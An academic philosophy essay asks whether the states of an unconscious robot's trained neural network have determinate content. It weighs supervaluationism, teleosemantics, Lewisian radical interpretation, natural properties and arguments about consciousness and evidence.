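Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, think that the method goes wrong at its first step. Suppose that Al has hair on one ninth of his head and that there is no fact about whether he is bald. They argue that the indeterminacy of such cases is part of the meaning of "bald", since nobody could discover that people with that much hair are bald after all. An interpretation that makes "Al is bald" true would then violate a conceptual truth, as would one on which something is both red and pink. Supervaluationists cannot easily dismiss this objection, since they introduced penumbral connections to protect conceptual truths.

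One reply is that an interpretation preserves a word's meaning as long as it keeps all the clear cases. Fodor and Lepore answer with a calendar example. If a reform skips a day, some dates that would have been Mondays become Tuesdays, but "Tuesday" still means the same thing. If the reform instead abolishes Tuesdays, leaving a six-day week, the meanings change. They conclude that meaning depends on conceptual truths such as "A week has seven days", not on which days the word covers.

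Fine's treatment of "determinately" provides a better reply. "Determinately, Al is bald" is true on one interpretation only if "Al is bald" is true on all of them. Since Al is a borderline case, it is indeterminate whether he is bald even on an interpretation on which he is bald. The conceptual truth that Fodor and Lepore want to protect, that anyone with Al's amount of hair is a borderline case, is therefore supertrue. It conflicts with "Al is bald" only if being bald implies being determinately bald, and that conditional is not a logical truth.

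Fodor and Lepore argue that if a sentence can be true on an interpretation while it is indeterminate, then truth on an interpretation is not ordinary truth. They ask why truth on all the interpretations should then add up to ordinary truth. Sharing the word "true" doesn't make the two alike, just as, in their example, having a dogmatic friend is quite unlike having a friend who barks. This worry has some force for "bald", where the theorist invents the sharp lines, but less for partial denotation. If Field is right, rest mass was already one of the things that Newton's "mass" stood for, and "true with 'mass' as rest mass" is ordinary truth with one of those referents filled in.

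Mathematically, we can assign truth-values to "The number two is feeling blue", or even to tables and chairs, and then supervaluate over the results. So supervaluation can't show that G has content. It helps only if we have some other reason to think that G represents something.

### Unclear limits to the set

So far there have been exactly three admissible interpretations, but in practice it may be unclear which interpretations are admissible. Suppose the robot met a few hares in training and steered toward some of them. It may then be unclear whether "rabbits and hares" is an admissible reading of G. When a hare is in front of the camera and no rabbit is near, the combination of G and "nearby" is unsettled if that reading is admissible and superfalse if it isn't. So if it is unclear whether the reading is admissible, it is also unclear whether the combination is unsettled.

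The limits of the set of acceptable interpretations may themselves be unclear. Fine calls this higher-order vagueness and builds it into the theory. There may be several acceptable ways to draw the set, several acceptable ways to draw the collection of those sets, and so on. This weakens the logic of "determinately". With a single sharp set, whatever is determinate is determinately determinate. When the set's limits are unclear, this principle fails, although whatever is determinate is still true.

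This raises the question of whether the limits of the set of candidates ever become sharp. Fine considers counting a sentence as true only if it is true on every candidate that any acceptable way of drawing the limits would include. Every doubtful case then clearly counts as unsettled. The only alternative he sees is that the set is intrinsically vague, which would make the facts about what words mean intrinsically vague too.

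How much this matters in practice for the robot depends on which candidates are doubtful. With a live rabbit in front of the camera, G and "nearby" are accurate together whether or not we admit the reading with hares, so verdicts like this don't need a sharp limit on which candidates we admit. But if water were a doubtful candidate, it would be unclear whether even this simple case was settled.

Fine later proposed a different approach to vagueness from the one he had defended in 1975. The later approach concerns how vagueness relates to a range of cases, not just to a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes his 2020 position as a challenge to the possibility of a borderline case. This is awkward for supervaluationists about "bald", a word whose cases form a gradual series. It seems less awkward for G, since rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages are three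 distinct candidates and don't form such a series.

### A rival that keeps classical truth

Hannes Leitgeb's Ramsey semantics starts from the same set of admissible interpretations and does something different with it. Classical semantics assumes that a language has one intended interpretation, which the facts determine, and defines truth as truth on that interpretation. Leitgeb gives up the assumption that the facts determine just one. He replaces "the intended interpretation" with the weaker claim that there is some admissible interpretation on which truth depends, without specifying which. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested treating the theoretical terms of science in this way, by replacing each with "there is something that...".)

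One of Leitgeb's examples is the square root sign. Textbooks on the real numbers define it only for zero and the positive numbers, so the definition doesn't settle whether 2 is a square root of −4. Supervaluationists hold that the sentence "2 is the square root of −4" has no truth-value, whereas Leitgeb holds that it is either true or false, but not determinately either. He also disagrees with epistemicists, who think the facts determine a single interpretation, even though we can't tell which.

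The advantage is that classical logic holds in full. Every sentence is true or false, "A" and "It is true that A" are equivalent everywhere, and conditional reasoning and argument by cases work for truth as usual. (Inside such arguments, one still can't move from "true" to "determinately true".) Fine can match part of this by allowing a second notion of truth that obeys the equivalence and defining ordinary truth as determinate truth in this second sense.

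For G, Ramsey semantics implies that "G represents rabbits" has a truth-value that no fact about the network or its surroundings determines. Whether this is better than having no truth-value depends largely on which principles one would rather keep. On either account, the engineers can establish only claims that are true on every admissible interpretation, and these claims are the same on both. Supervaluationist terms are more convenient for asking how much the facts about a network settle, because "true" then applies only to what the facts settle.

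### Where the set comes from

Both accounts must start with a set of admissible interpretations. Fine officially treats "admissible" as a primitive notion, which his theory uses without defining. García-Carpintero's *Supervaluationism and the Report of Vague Contents* quotes Vann McGee on the consequence, which is that model theory is just mathematics and so "can't explain anything about language use".

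García-Carpintero accepts this and looks for the explanation in a separate philosophical thesis he calls vagueness as semantic indecision. On this thesis, speakers' thoughts and practices narrow the interpretations to a class but never pick one member of it. That is reasonable to believe about people, but García-Carpintero also takes supervaluationists to assume that meaning depends on the rational activities of conscious, potentially reflective beings, and an unconscious network is not such a being. If its states have an admissible set at all, its training, its structure or its interactions with the world must explain why.

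Smith and Brogaard give a more specific account of how people narrow the set. A thirsty man who drains his glass speaks truly when he calls it empty, because the film of water and soap inside doesn't count for his purposes. A hygiene inspector looking at the same glass through a microscope would speak falsely if she called it empty. Similarly, someone who looks at Mont Blanc from a distance refers indifferently to chunks of reality that include the mountain's rabbits and chunks that don't. A question about the rabbits then draws attention to them and excludes the chunks that include them. What the speaker pays attention to helps to fix the set in these cases, but this account leads to the same difficulty, since it is not obvious what would help to fix the set for G.

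The engineers don't need to name every candidate to use the method. Fine points out that we can understand what a precise shade of red is without being able to specify one, and a general condition could likewise define the admissible set for G. But the engineers do need that condition, because the result depends on which candidates are in the set. If the candidates are rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages, then when the robot stops beside a rabbit, it is supertrue that it has found what G represents. If we replace rabbit stages with water, the same claim is unsettled. Both calculations are correct, and neither gives a reason to prefer one set over the other.

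## Deciding which interpretations are admissible

The loosest rule admits any interpretation that preserves which of the network's whole thoughts are true. This admits far too many interpretations, but we can use it as a baseline for judging which ones each further constraint removes.

### Shuffling three objects

Suppose a rabbit, a cat and a garden ornament are in front of the camera, and the network has a separate pattern for each (R, C and O). Another pattern, M, marks things as moving. Only the rabbit is moving, so R combined with M is true, while C with M and O with M are false.

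We can now replace the rabbit with the cat, the cat with the ornament and the ornament with the rabbit. R then refers to the cat, C to the ornament and O to the rabbit. M applied only to the rabbit, so after the same replacement it applies only to the cat.

| Pattern | Ordinary referent | Does M apply to it? | Shuffled referent | Does shuffled M apply to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | the rabbit | yes | the cat | yes |
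| C | the cat | no | the ornament | no |
| O | the ornament | no | the rabbit | no |

Every combination keeps its truth-value. To keep the truth-conditions too, we can read M as a stranger property, which the cat has whenever the rabbit is moving, the ornament has whenever the cat is moving, and the rabbit has whenever the ornament is moving. R combined with M is then true exactly when the rabbit is moving. An interpretation like this is called "twisted" because it gives each concept a bizarre referent, but the changes cancel out, so whole thoughts keep their truth-conditions.

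This works for any one-to-one replacement φ. A name that referred to *a* now refers to φ(*a*), and a predicate that applied to *a* now applies to φ(*a*). The new referent therefore falls under the new predicate exactly when the old referent fell under the old one. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, proves the result for much richer languages, including ones with tenses, quantifiers such as "every", and words such as "I". So under the loosest rule, R partially denotes every object, and G, the pattern that appears when a rabbit comes into view, could stand for any collection with as many members as there are rabbits.

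Twisting the referents of its parts doesn't change what would satisfy a want. But the rule presupposes these satisfaction conditions, and nobody has told the engineers what they are for the robot. Further constraints therefore have to settle the conditions of whole thoughts as well as remove twisted referents for the parts.

Hilary Putnam, who made this kind of argument famous, thought that no constraint could rule out the twisted interpretations. If we add that a term must refer to something that causes its use, Putnam replies that we have only added another sentence to our theory, which a twisted interpretation can make true by reinterpreting the word "causes". David Lewis answers that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make our statement of it true. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds this answer wholly persuasive. The answer is easy to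 accept for the robot, because the constraint was never part of the robot's theory. The engineers state it in a language they already understand, and what matters is whether rabbits really cause G.

### Causes

Michael Devitt proposed a constraint of this kind, which requires the referent of a basic term to be part of the causal explanation of why the speaker uses the term as she does. If the cat had no part in producing R, R can't refer to the cat. G can't refer to the number seven either, since numbers don't cause anything.

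Even a very weak causal constraint can rule out many interpretations. To show that indeterminacy "need not mean that anything goes", Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, makes up a deliberately crude theory on which every fact that helped cause a thought is part of its content. On this theory, his thought that his mother is tall has the content that she is 180 centimetres tall, and also that he is visiting his parents for Christmas, because the visit made him think about her height. It doesn't have the content that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, because that fact played no part in causing the thought.

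The crude theory allows G to be about the rabbit, the side of it facing the camera, the light it reflects, the image on the camera's sensor or even the charge in the battery. It also makes error impossible. If a garden ornament sets off G at dusk, the ornament is among the causes, so G is about the ornament on that occasion and the robot has made no mistake. An engineer who wants to say that the robot mistook the ornament for a rabbit must distinguish what causes G from what is supposed to cause it.

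### Function and the frog

Teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content by biological function, bases this distinction on history. Bergman illustrates it with an idealised frog. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision and projects an image onto its retina. The frog's nervous system responds with a state, X, whose physical features vary with the speck's position and speed. X makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue. The tongue hits the speck, and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect, and digesting it makes the frog a little more likely to survive and breed, which helps to keep the mechanism in existence.

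Following Ruth Millikan, Bergman calls a condition "Normal" if it is of the same kind as the conditions that explain why the mechanism worked for the frog's ancestors. X has a given content if that content must hold for X to be related to the world in the Normal way. This makes error possible, because X can occur when Normal conditions are absent.

Several contents pass this test, because in the successes that explain the mechanism, a speck was flitting by, an insect was flitting by, and there was an image on the retina. Bergman uses "indeterminacy profile" for the set of contents that a theory allows a representation to have. Karen Neander prefers the speck, roughly because specks are what Normally trigger X. Millikan's view supports the insect, because snapping at a speck is useful only if the speck is food. Hardly anyone accepts the retinal image, and Bergman leaves open whether to tolerate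 it or add a condition that excludes it.

Unlike rabbits and rabbit parts, the speck and the insect are not near-equivalents. If someone fires a pellet past the frog, X is accurate on the speck reading and inaccurate on the insect reading. So function excludes the moon and the pond, but it leaves candidates that give different results for X's accuracy in situations anyone could set up.

Worse candidates also fit the history. One is the condition that something is either an insect before some future moment *t* or a pellet after *t*. All the ancestral successes happened before *t*, so they fit this condition as well as they fit "insect", and history alone can't rule it out. Bergman also describes later cases that would fit it, in which a kindly researcher feeds the frog whenever it catches a pellet. Philosophers call such categories "grue-like", after an invented colour word that applies to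 green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. We can make up as many of them as we like. Bergman suggests ruling them out by assuming, without further analysis, that some resemblances are natural and others aren't. He thinks this is legitimate because many other parts of philosophy need the same assumption.

Manolo Martínez raised a related worry about specks that move too fast for any frog to catch. We might want to say what X represents when such a speck passes, but no ancestor ever caught one. Rules for interpreting X that agree about every catchable speck can disagree about these, much as plus and quus give the same results for small numbers but different results for larger ones.

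Function doesn't remove twisted readings of properties and relations either. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, considers a word-like part of a perceptual state whose function is to be produced by two things standing in a certain spatial relation. Suppose we shuffle the objects, so that each is assigned a replacement, and say that the replacements of two things stand in a twisted relation exactly when the things themselves stand in the ordinary one. Then some pair stands in the ordinary relation exactly when some pair stands in the twisted one, so a part with the function of responding to one also has the function of responding to the other. Blocking this result would require a notion of cause or function that distinguishes between conditions that can never occur apart, and Williams didn't want to build one into the foundations of his theory.

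### From ancestors to training

Bergman defines function by the evolutionary success of a lineage. The robot has no ancestors, but its training offers a similar kind of explanation. A training procedure runs the robot through many trials, scores them, and adjusts the network's connections to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the robot scored points for stopping beside rabbits, the link from G to the route planner exists partly because rabbits were there when G appeared in successful trials. We could call a condition Normal for the network if it resembles the conditions that explain its past scores.

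This gives G a profile much like the frog's. A brown shape crossed the camera's view, a rabbit was there, and an image formed on the sensor. There was also a chance to score, which corresponds to the frog's food. If every rabbit in training had worn a collar with a transmitter, and the scoring program had awarded points when the collar came close, collars would explain the scores at least as directly as rabbits do, so "collar" would also belong on the list. The engineers have an advantage over biologists because they wrote the scoring program and can look up what it responded to.

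Training is only partly like evolution. The frog's mechanism lasts because frogs breed, whereas training changes a single network, which may or may not be copied afterwards. A network may also contain patterns that never affected a score, and under the theory those have no content even if they become useful later. Someone could reasonably say that training produces only something like a function. This matters less for interpreting G than it might seem, since the theory requires a history that explains why the mechanism is there, and the network has one.

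Experience plays no part in the theory. The frog's X qualifies because of what it does and where it came from, and a state of an unconscious network could qualify in the same way. The drawback is that content depends on the past. If a perfect duplicate of the network came together by chance, its states would have no function and hence no content. Williams accepts the same consequence for a chance duplicate of a person, but Pautz thinks such a duplicate would share our experiences and what they represent.

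Bergman's profile also has a sharp boundary, which Fine's set of admissible interpretations did not need to have. A representation has a given profile because it meets the condition for each content on it. If it met the conditions for two profiles, one containing P and Q and the other Q and R, it would have a single profile containing all three. For this reason, Bergman doubts that profiles can explain vagueness. Profiles may still be somewhat vague because the theory's own terms are vague. For example, it is unclear how much a few hares must have contributed to the robot's scores before "rabbits and hares" counts as part of the explanation.

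### Radical interpretation

The constraints so far apply to each state separately. A second family applies to beliefs and wants jointly, because they explain behaviour together. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis is asking how far the physical facts determine the answer, not how anyone would discover it, and he assumes that whatever they leave open is indeterminate.

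Lewis lists six common-sense principles about people that connect these facts. Four concern language. For example, what Karl could be brought to say should normally reveal what he believes, and fairly simple rules should generate the meanings of his sentences. The robot has no language, so only the other two principles apply to it.

- **Rationalization**: the beliefs and wants we ascribe to Karl must give him good reasons for what he does. In the language of decision theory, of all the things he could do at a given time, the one he does should have the highest expected utility. This is the average desirability of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks they are.
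- **Charity**: Karl should believe what he ought to believe and want what he ought to want. In Lewis's improved version, some single method of learning must lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we ascribe to him. Some single set of basic values must likewise lead from our beliefs to our wants and from his beliefs to his.

Rationalization alone rules out very few interpretations. We could still interpret the robot as wanting water and wrongly expecting to find some behind the hedge, or even as wanting, at each moment, to make exactly the movement it is making.

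Charity about beliefs rules out the water reading. In every trial, the camera has shown no water behind the hedge, and the robot has found none on arrival. No learning method that we could share would lead from this record to the belief that there is water wherever there is a rabbit. Lewis's principle requires the ascribed beliefs to follow from the evidence, so it allows mistakes that the evidence explains, such as taking an ornament for a rabbit at dusk.

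Charity about wants is harder to apply. What ought a wheeled robot to want? Lewis knew that training can change a person's basic values, and his example is someone who learns to like raw eel. Since common sense doesn't say exactly how training does this, he proposed to set the effect aside and not to apply the principle too strictly. With Karl, this leaves a large stock of shared human values to work with. For the robot, training may be the only source of its values, and setting it aside leaves almost nothing. Finding a rabbit, reaching a collar and scoring points are all goals that a sensible agent in the robot's position might have, as far as this principle is concerned. (The same difficulty comes back when people try to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour by assuming that it is rational.)

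Donald Davidson's radical interpreter starts instead from which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances, and works out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) explains that she can't start with detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, because those are part of what she is trying to find out. Davidson therefore relies on charity, which means looking for a reading on which the speaker is mostly right. Lewis objected that this approach puts too much weight on language and too little on what people do. Byrne's *Interpretivism* adds that holding a sentence true is already an attitude, which an interpreter starting from purely physical facts would also have to identify. The robot has no sentences to hold true, so Lewis's version suits it better.

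Daniel Dennett's related view doesn't require sentences either. In an example that Byrne discusses, someone playing against a chess computer predicts its moves by supposing that it thinks it ought to get its queen out early. For Dennett, a system has a belief if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief. The robot could certainly meet this standard. But whether we attribute to it the goal of finding rabbits, reaching collars or scoring points, we predict the same behaviour as long as rabbits, collars and points occur together.

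### Ties and kinds

Lewis expected some indeterminacy to remain. He thought it hopeless to deny that the truth-conditions of whole sentences leave the meanings of their parts open, so nothing he had proposed up to that point rules out twisted referents. He also accepted that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may fit equally well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he did not accept that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about someone's beliefs and desires. He wrote that anyone who proved otherwise would have proved that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

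Lewis called this a credo, and it is much easier to accept for Karl than for the robot. Most of us are sure that Karl has definite beliefs, so a tie between two readings of him suggests that our theory is missing something. Nobody is as sure about the robot, so if two readings of its network tie, our theory may not be missing anything.

Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, treats the possibility more mildly. If several interpretations are better than the rest but conflict with each other, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate where those interpretations conflict. Lewis sees two natural ways to talk about such attitudes. We can ascribe only what all the best interpretations agree on, as a supervaluationist does, or, more daringly, we can ascribe everything that any of them assigns. Bergman's account of the frog is closer to the second policy. When the pellet flies past, a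 supervaluationist says it is unsettled whether X is accurate, while Bergman says that X has two contents and is right in one respect and wrong in another.

The postscripts also correct the original question, which considered Karl in isolation. Lewis compares him to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. Suppose a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17. One calculator has a manufacturing defect, so the state doesn't play its usual role there. It is still the state of having that number in register 17, because that's what it is in calculators of the same kind.

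This seems right for the robot too. If a thousand robots run copies of the same trained network and one has a scratched lens, so that G appears when it sees cats, we would say that this robot mistakes cats for rabbits. But the network's kind could be the copies of this trained network, every network with the same layout of connections, or everything the same procedure might have produced. Two networks with the same layout and different training may use the same unit for different things, so counting only the copies looks best for interpreting G. Lewis counts an unclear kind as a further source of indeterminacy.

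None of this assumes that Karl is conscious. Lewis starts from physical facts, and he counts as evidence whatever has affected Karl's senses, described in physical terms. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, attacks Davidson's principle of charity and prefers a method that ascribes perceptual experiences before beliefs and meanings. If experiences must come first, we can't begin to interpret an unconscious network. A defender of Lewis could reply that the method needs experience only for information about the surroundings, which a camera also supplies. The success of this reply depends on whether unconscious information can be evidence for anything.

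### Natural properties

One way to remove the twisted referents still in the set would be to give whole thoughts more detailed content. If the content of "the rabbit is moving" is a structure containing the rabbit and the property of moving, then a thought about the cat and some odd property has a different content, even if the two thoughts are true in exactly the same circumstances. Williams confirms in his 2005 thesis that the shuffling argument fails when contents are structured this way. He adds that the leading accounts of how thoughts get their contents determine only the circumstances in which those thoughts are true. Unless someone says what makes one structure the correct one, it will be indeterminate which structure a thought has, and the twisted readings will be admissible again.

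Lewis preferred to restrict the referents. In his view, any set of objects has a corresponding property, that of belonging to the set, so there is always a property for a twisted interpretation to use (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*). But some properties are more natural than others. Being negatively charged, for example, is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon (Dorr and Hawthorne, *Naturalness*). Lewis suggested measuring naturalness by length of definition. A few basic properties, perhaps including mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and any other property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in terms of these. The best interpretation balances fitting the subject against choosing natural referents.

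The twisted reading of M does badly on this measure, because defining it means defining moving and then adding the whole scheme of replacements. "Insect before *t* or pellet after *t*" is also longer than "insect". Naturalness also counts against readings that fit everywhere the robot has been but differ elsewhere, such as a relation that matches being nearby everywhere the robot will ever go but is something else on Mars. Williams calls these "bubble" interpretations. They pose a separate problem from the shuffled referents, because they change the truth-conditions of whole thoughts about distant places.

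Interpretations in terms of rabbits, undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages all remain admissible. Williams's thesis examines whether simplicity could be a reason to prefer whole animals, which last through time, or momentary stages. A theory that uses stages needs an extra relation to connect the stages of one animal. Using whole animals avoids this relation, but only because they already contain the same information. He finds little difference in simplicity between the two and regards the remaining indeterminacy as harmless.

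Naturalness alone can't be relied on to pick out the right candidates among those that matter, because a short definition is easier to give for a simple surface feature than for an animal. "Brown moving patch" is presumably far closer to the language of physics than "rabbit" is, and "speck" is closer than "insect". If naturalness alone settled the matter, most creatures would turn out to think about patches and specks. An interpreter has to balance naturalness against function and rationality, as Lewis suggests, but he doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

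Preferring natural properties does help to allow for error. Suppose G appears for rabbits and also for one type of brown cushion. The robot is wrong about the cushions if we read G as "rabbit", the more natural property, and never wrong if we read it as "rabbit or brown cushion". But if the cushions earned points in training, the less natural reading fits the network's history better, and a strong preference for naturalness would make us ignore what the network learned to detect.

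The notion of naturalness is controversial. Stalnaker thinks Lewis needs to assume only that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others regardless of our theories, which Stalnaker considers a modest and plausible commitment. Dorr and Hawthorne report that other philosophers regard all talk of naturalness as a serious turn for the worse. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) tries to rebuild several of Lewis's theories, including his account of reference, without natural properties. Philosophers even disagree about what Lewis proposed, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* gives four arguments against the usual reading of him.

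If the distinction is sound, it applies to any system, even one with no history or experiences, because it ranks the things a state might refer to regardless of which system has the state.

### Sally and the demon

Williams's 2021 paper defends Lewis's preference for natural referents, which can look arbitrary, by tying naturalness to rationality. In Williams's view, the correct interpretation of a thinker is the one that makes her most responsive to reasons, given her evidence and her dispositions to act. One way to respond to reasons is to believe the best explanation of what one has seen, and twisted properties are useless in explanations. If we interpret Sally, his imagined thinker, as explaining her observations with twisted properties, we attribute bad explanations to her, and so make her less responsive to reasons than she is on the ordinary interpretation.

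This succeeds where Lewis's Rationalization and Charity failed. A twisted hypothesis is true in the same circumstances as the ordinary one, so it predicts the same observations, but how well a hypothesis explains those observations also depends on which properties it uses.

Imogen Dickie objects to Williams with an example. Sally watches some balls, notices that the red ones turn upwards, and concludes that all red balls do. In fact a demon is hitting the balls in whatever direction it likes, regardless of colour. Neither redness nor its twisted counterpart explains anything in this world, so Williams seems to have no reason to say that Sally's concept stands for redness. If the demon can do the same for other properties, her thoughts have no determinate reference at all. Dickie finds this unbelievable, because Sally is following a particular ball with her eyes and getting its features right,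 and surely she is thinking about that ball.

Williams replies that a good explanation doesn't have to be true. Sally's hypothesis is simple, predicts what she has seen and uses properties of the right sort. She reasoned well from misleading data. The twisted hypothesis would still have been a bad one, so the ordinary reading makes her more reasonable.

This moves the dispute to what "properties of the right sort" means. If a property counts only when it does explanatory work in the thinker's own world, redness doesn't count in the demon's world, and Dickie is right. Williams applies Alvin Plantinga's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a properly functioning system that aims at truth and is reliable in normal circumstances. A habit of explaining things by their colours would be unreliable in the demon's world, which seems to favour Dickie too. Williams answers that the habit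 has to be reliable only in normal worlds, and that a world is abnormal if some property fit for explaining things explains nothing there. The demon's world is therefore abnormal even for people who have always lived there.

The position is consistent, but it depends mostly on how Williams defines a normal world. He chooses that definition because he is already convinced that Sally's belief is justified, and anyone who isn't convinced has little other reason to accept it. He also discusses only this one case and doesn't claim to refute Dickie's general suspicion that a thinker could be cut off from good reasons and still think about things.

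A network could be trained in something like the demon's world, since engineers often train robots in computer simulations. A simulated rabbit may be brown and may run from the robot, but the program controls its colour and movement separately, and even its legs don't cause it to run. A network that learned only in such a simulation would be in Sally's position throughout its training. By Williams's definition, its whole training environment would be abnormal, but its concepts could still stand for colours and shapes.

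Whether the argument applies to the robot depends on what happens inside it. Williams intends his framework to cover octopuses, aliens and future general AI, and he doesn't assume that they all think in something like sentences, so he first asks which kind of interpretation suits the thinker. A thinker with language-like states needs an interpretation that gives contents to the parts of those states, and one that thinks in maps needs a different kind. Williams considers a system that produces Sally's behaviour by looking up every response in a gigantic table to be no smarter than a toaster, and neither kind of interpretation suits it.

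If the robot's network works more like a map, it may have no parts that act like words. In that case, there would be nothing to twist, and the engineers would have to stop asking what G refers to on its own. If G acts like a word but the network only uses it to steer toward whatever activates it, and never to explain anything, then twisting G doesn't make the network accept a worse explanation. Williams's argument therefore doesn't rule out twisted readings of G, because it applies only to concepts that a system uses in hypotheses about the world.

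Training also matters to Plantinga's test, which requires a system that aims at truth. Training rewards high scores, so a part of the network aims at truth, in the relevant sense, only if training kept it because its accuracy raised the scores. That is plausible for whatever part tracks the rabbit's location, but much less plausible for a pattern that made the robot go faster regardless of what was there.

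Williams begins with perceptual experience, but he explains what an experience represents by its function, such as responding to reddish round things. A state of a camera-driven network could have that function whether or not the state is conscious. Williams says he has no theory of experience itself, so it is unclear whether an unconscious state with the right function could also give the network a reason to believe something.

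### The constraints side by side

Each row of the table assumes the constraints in the rows above it.

| Constraint | Candidates excluded | Candidates left | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the truth of whole thoughts | readings that change when a whole thought is true | every twisted interpretation | It takes the truth-conditions of whole thoughts for granted. |
| Causes | the number seven; the cat as referent of R | rabbits, their parts and stages, collars, reflected light, the sensor image, the battery | G could never be wrong. |
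| Function | whatever doesn't help to explain past success, such as an ornament at dusk | rabbits, brown shapes, collars, chances to score, the sensor image; grue-like and twisted properties | It needs natural resemblance, and training may supply only something like a function. |
| Rationality | wanting water and believing, against all the evidence, that it is there | finding rabbits, reaching collars and scoring points as goals; twisted properties | Charity about wants has little to work with in a network. |
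| Naturalness | twisted, grue-like and bubble readings | rabbits, their parts and stages; collars; brown shapes | It can favour surface features over animals, and some philosophers reject the notion. |
| Responsiveness to reasons | twisted readings of concepts that the system uses to explain things, now with a reason for excluding them | the same candidates as for naturalness | Dickie's demon world, and systems that form no hypotheses. |

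## What the absence of consciousness changes

None of the constraints on interpretation explicitly involves experience. Rabbits cause G, and training gives it something like a function, whether or not the network is conscious. But rationality and responsiveness to reasons both favour interpretations on which a system believes what its evidence supports, and a system without experiences may not have any evidence. Both constraints apply to the robot as they do to a person if a camera image can be evidence, but neither applies if only experiences can be. In that case, the reading on which the robot wants water is harder to exclude, because the main objection to it was that it goes against the robot's evidence.

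Philosophers disagree about how much the absence of consciousness matters to a network's content. On some theories of content, it makes no difference. On others, it means that more interpretations are admissible, that the network has only the content conscious beings give it, or that the network has no content at all.

### Reasons from function

Williams makes the best case that nothing is lost, explaining what Sally's experiences represent in terms of their function. Pautz objects with three claims. First, when Sally sees a tomato, any exact internal duplicate of her would have the same experience. Second, any creature with that experience would represent a round thing. Third, any creature that represents a round thing in experience has some reason to believe that one is there. Together, these claims imply that even a duplicate formed by chance, whose states have no function, would have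 such a reason. If the claims are true, reasons can't come from function.

Williams grants the first claim for the sake of argument and denies the other two. He says that by Plantinga's test only a system that aims at truth has reasons, and that the chance duplicate has no aims. He admits he is tempted to say her experience represents something. But he is also tempted to say that red things are *supposed* to trigger it. That must be a mistake if functions need a history, and he thinks both temptations involve the same error.

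If Williams is right, experience isn't enough for reasons. But for the robot to have reasons, function must be enough without experience, and the reply doesn't establish that. Williams mentions two theories of experience that he could accept. On the first, an experience is a sensation, and what it represents is a separate question. An unconscious state with the right function could then represent a rabbit and perhaps be evidence of one. On the second, having an experience is a way of representing the surroundings, and representing them depends on function. A network whose states had the right functions might then be conscious, contrary to the assumption. So we can safely remove experience and keep everything else only on the first theory.

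In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, Papineau (2023) defends a view of the first kind. He argues that having a certain experience is a concrete fact with causes and effects, whereas representing something is a relation to an abstract item, such as a truth-condition, and such relations don't cause anything. Pautz objects that representational facts, like other mental facts, can be causes because they depend on physical facts. Papineau replies that science has found no such abstract causes. He concludes that experiences represent things only through their contingent links with the surroundings, not by their own nature. A network's states can have such links too.

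### How experience helps to interpret Karl

In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz (2021) keeps much of Lewis's method for interpreting Karl but starts with Karl's experiences instead of the physical facts about him. Pautz then adds everything else in stages.

1. Karl has experiences of colours, shapes and movements. His brain states determine which experiences he has, but being conscious of something is not the same as any physical relation to it.
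2. He has simple beliefs and wants. They are the ones that all the best interpretations assign to him, and the best interpretations make him as rational as possible, given his experiences and what he is disposed to do.
3. His community invents a language. The first words get their meanings from these simple beliefs, and later words get theirs mostly from rules for their use.
4. By understanding and accepting sentences, Karl comes to believe things he couldn't believe without language, for example about neutrinos.

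Experience excludes odd interpretations at the second stage. Suppose Karl sees a rock flying toward him and moves aside. His behaviour fits an interpretation on which he believes the rock is moving away, wants it to hit him, and expects that stepping aside will magically bring it back. But seeing the rock coming gives him a reason to believe that it is coming, so this interpretation makes him needlessly irrational.

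When experience gives no reason either way, the method does not pick out a single interpretation. Pautz imagines that Karl, before he has any language, has a mechanism that makes him wave his arms whenever there are exactly 167 shells in front of him. Karl might believe that there are 167 shells and want to wave at 167, or he might wrongly believe that there are 168 and want to wave at 168. He can see the difference between three shells and four but not between 167 and 168, so nothing he sees favours either interpretation. The robot's water reading has the same structure, so ruling it out requires a reason for belief.

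Williams doesn't accept that experience sets such a limit. He imagines a creature without language that watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each one, and closes the gate after the eleventh. With a much larger memory, it could do the same with millions. No single experience would show it the total, but it could work that out from many simple memories. If this gives the creature a reason for a precise belief, processing can sometimes provide reasons that perception doesn't. Karl's mechanism responds to the pile without counting anything, so one can accept both verdicts. For the robot, they suggest looking at how the network arrives at its states as well as what triggers them.

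Pautz also considers Robot Karl, which behaves like Karl and has states that play similar roles, but is not conscious of anything. He thinks that many interpretations of its "perceptions", "evidence", "beliefs" and "desires" would be equally good, and none would be uniquely correct.

On Pautz's theory, Robot Karl lacks evidence. It also has no pains, so it lacks the reason that a severe pain gives Karl to want the pain to stop. And it has no actions in Pautz's sense. To interpret Karl's actions, we must first separate them from mere movements, such as a stumble. We can't do this by asking which movements his wants caused, because his wants are what we are trying to find. Pautz therefore counts something as Karl's action if Karl experiences himself as making it happen. Without such experiences, the robot's turn toward the hedge is no more an action than its wobble on loose gravel. Language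 doesn't make up for this, since Pautz holds that a robot without experiences doesn't really understand any words.

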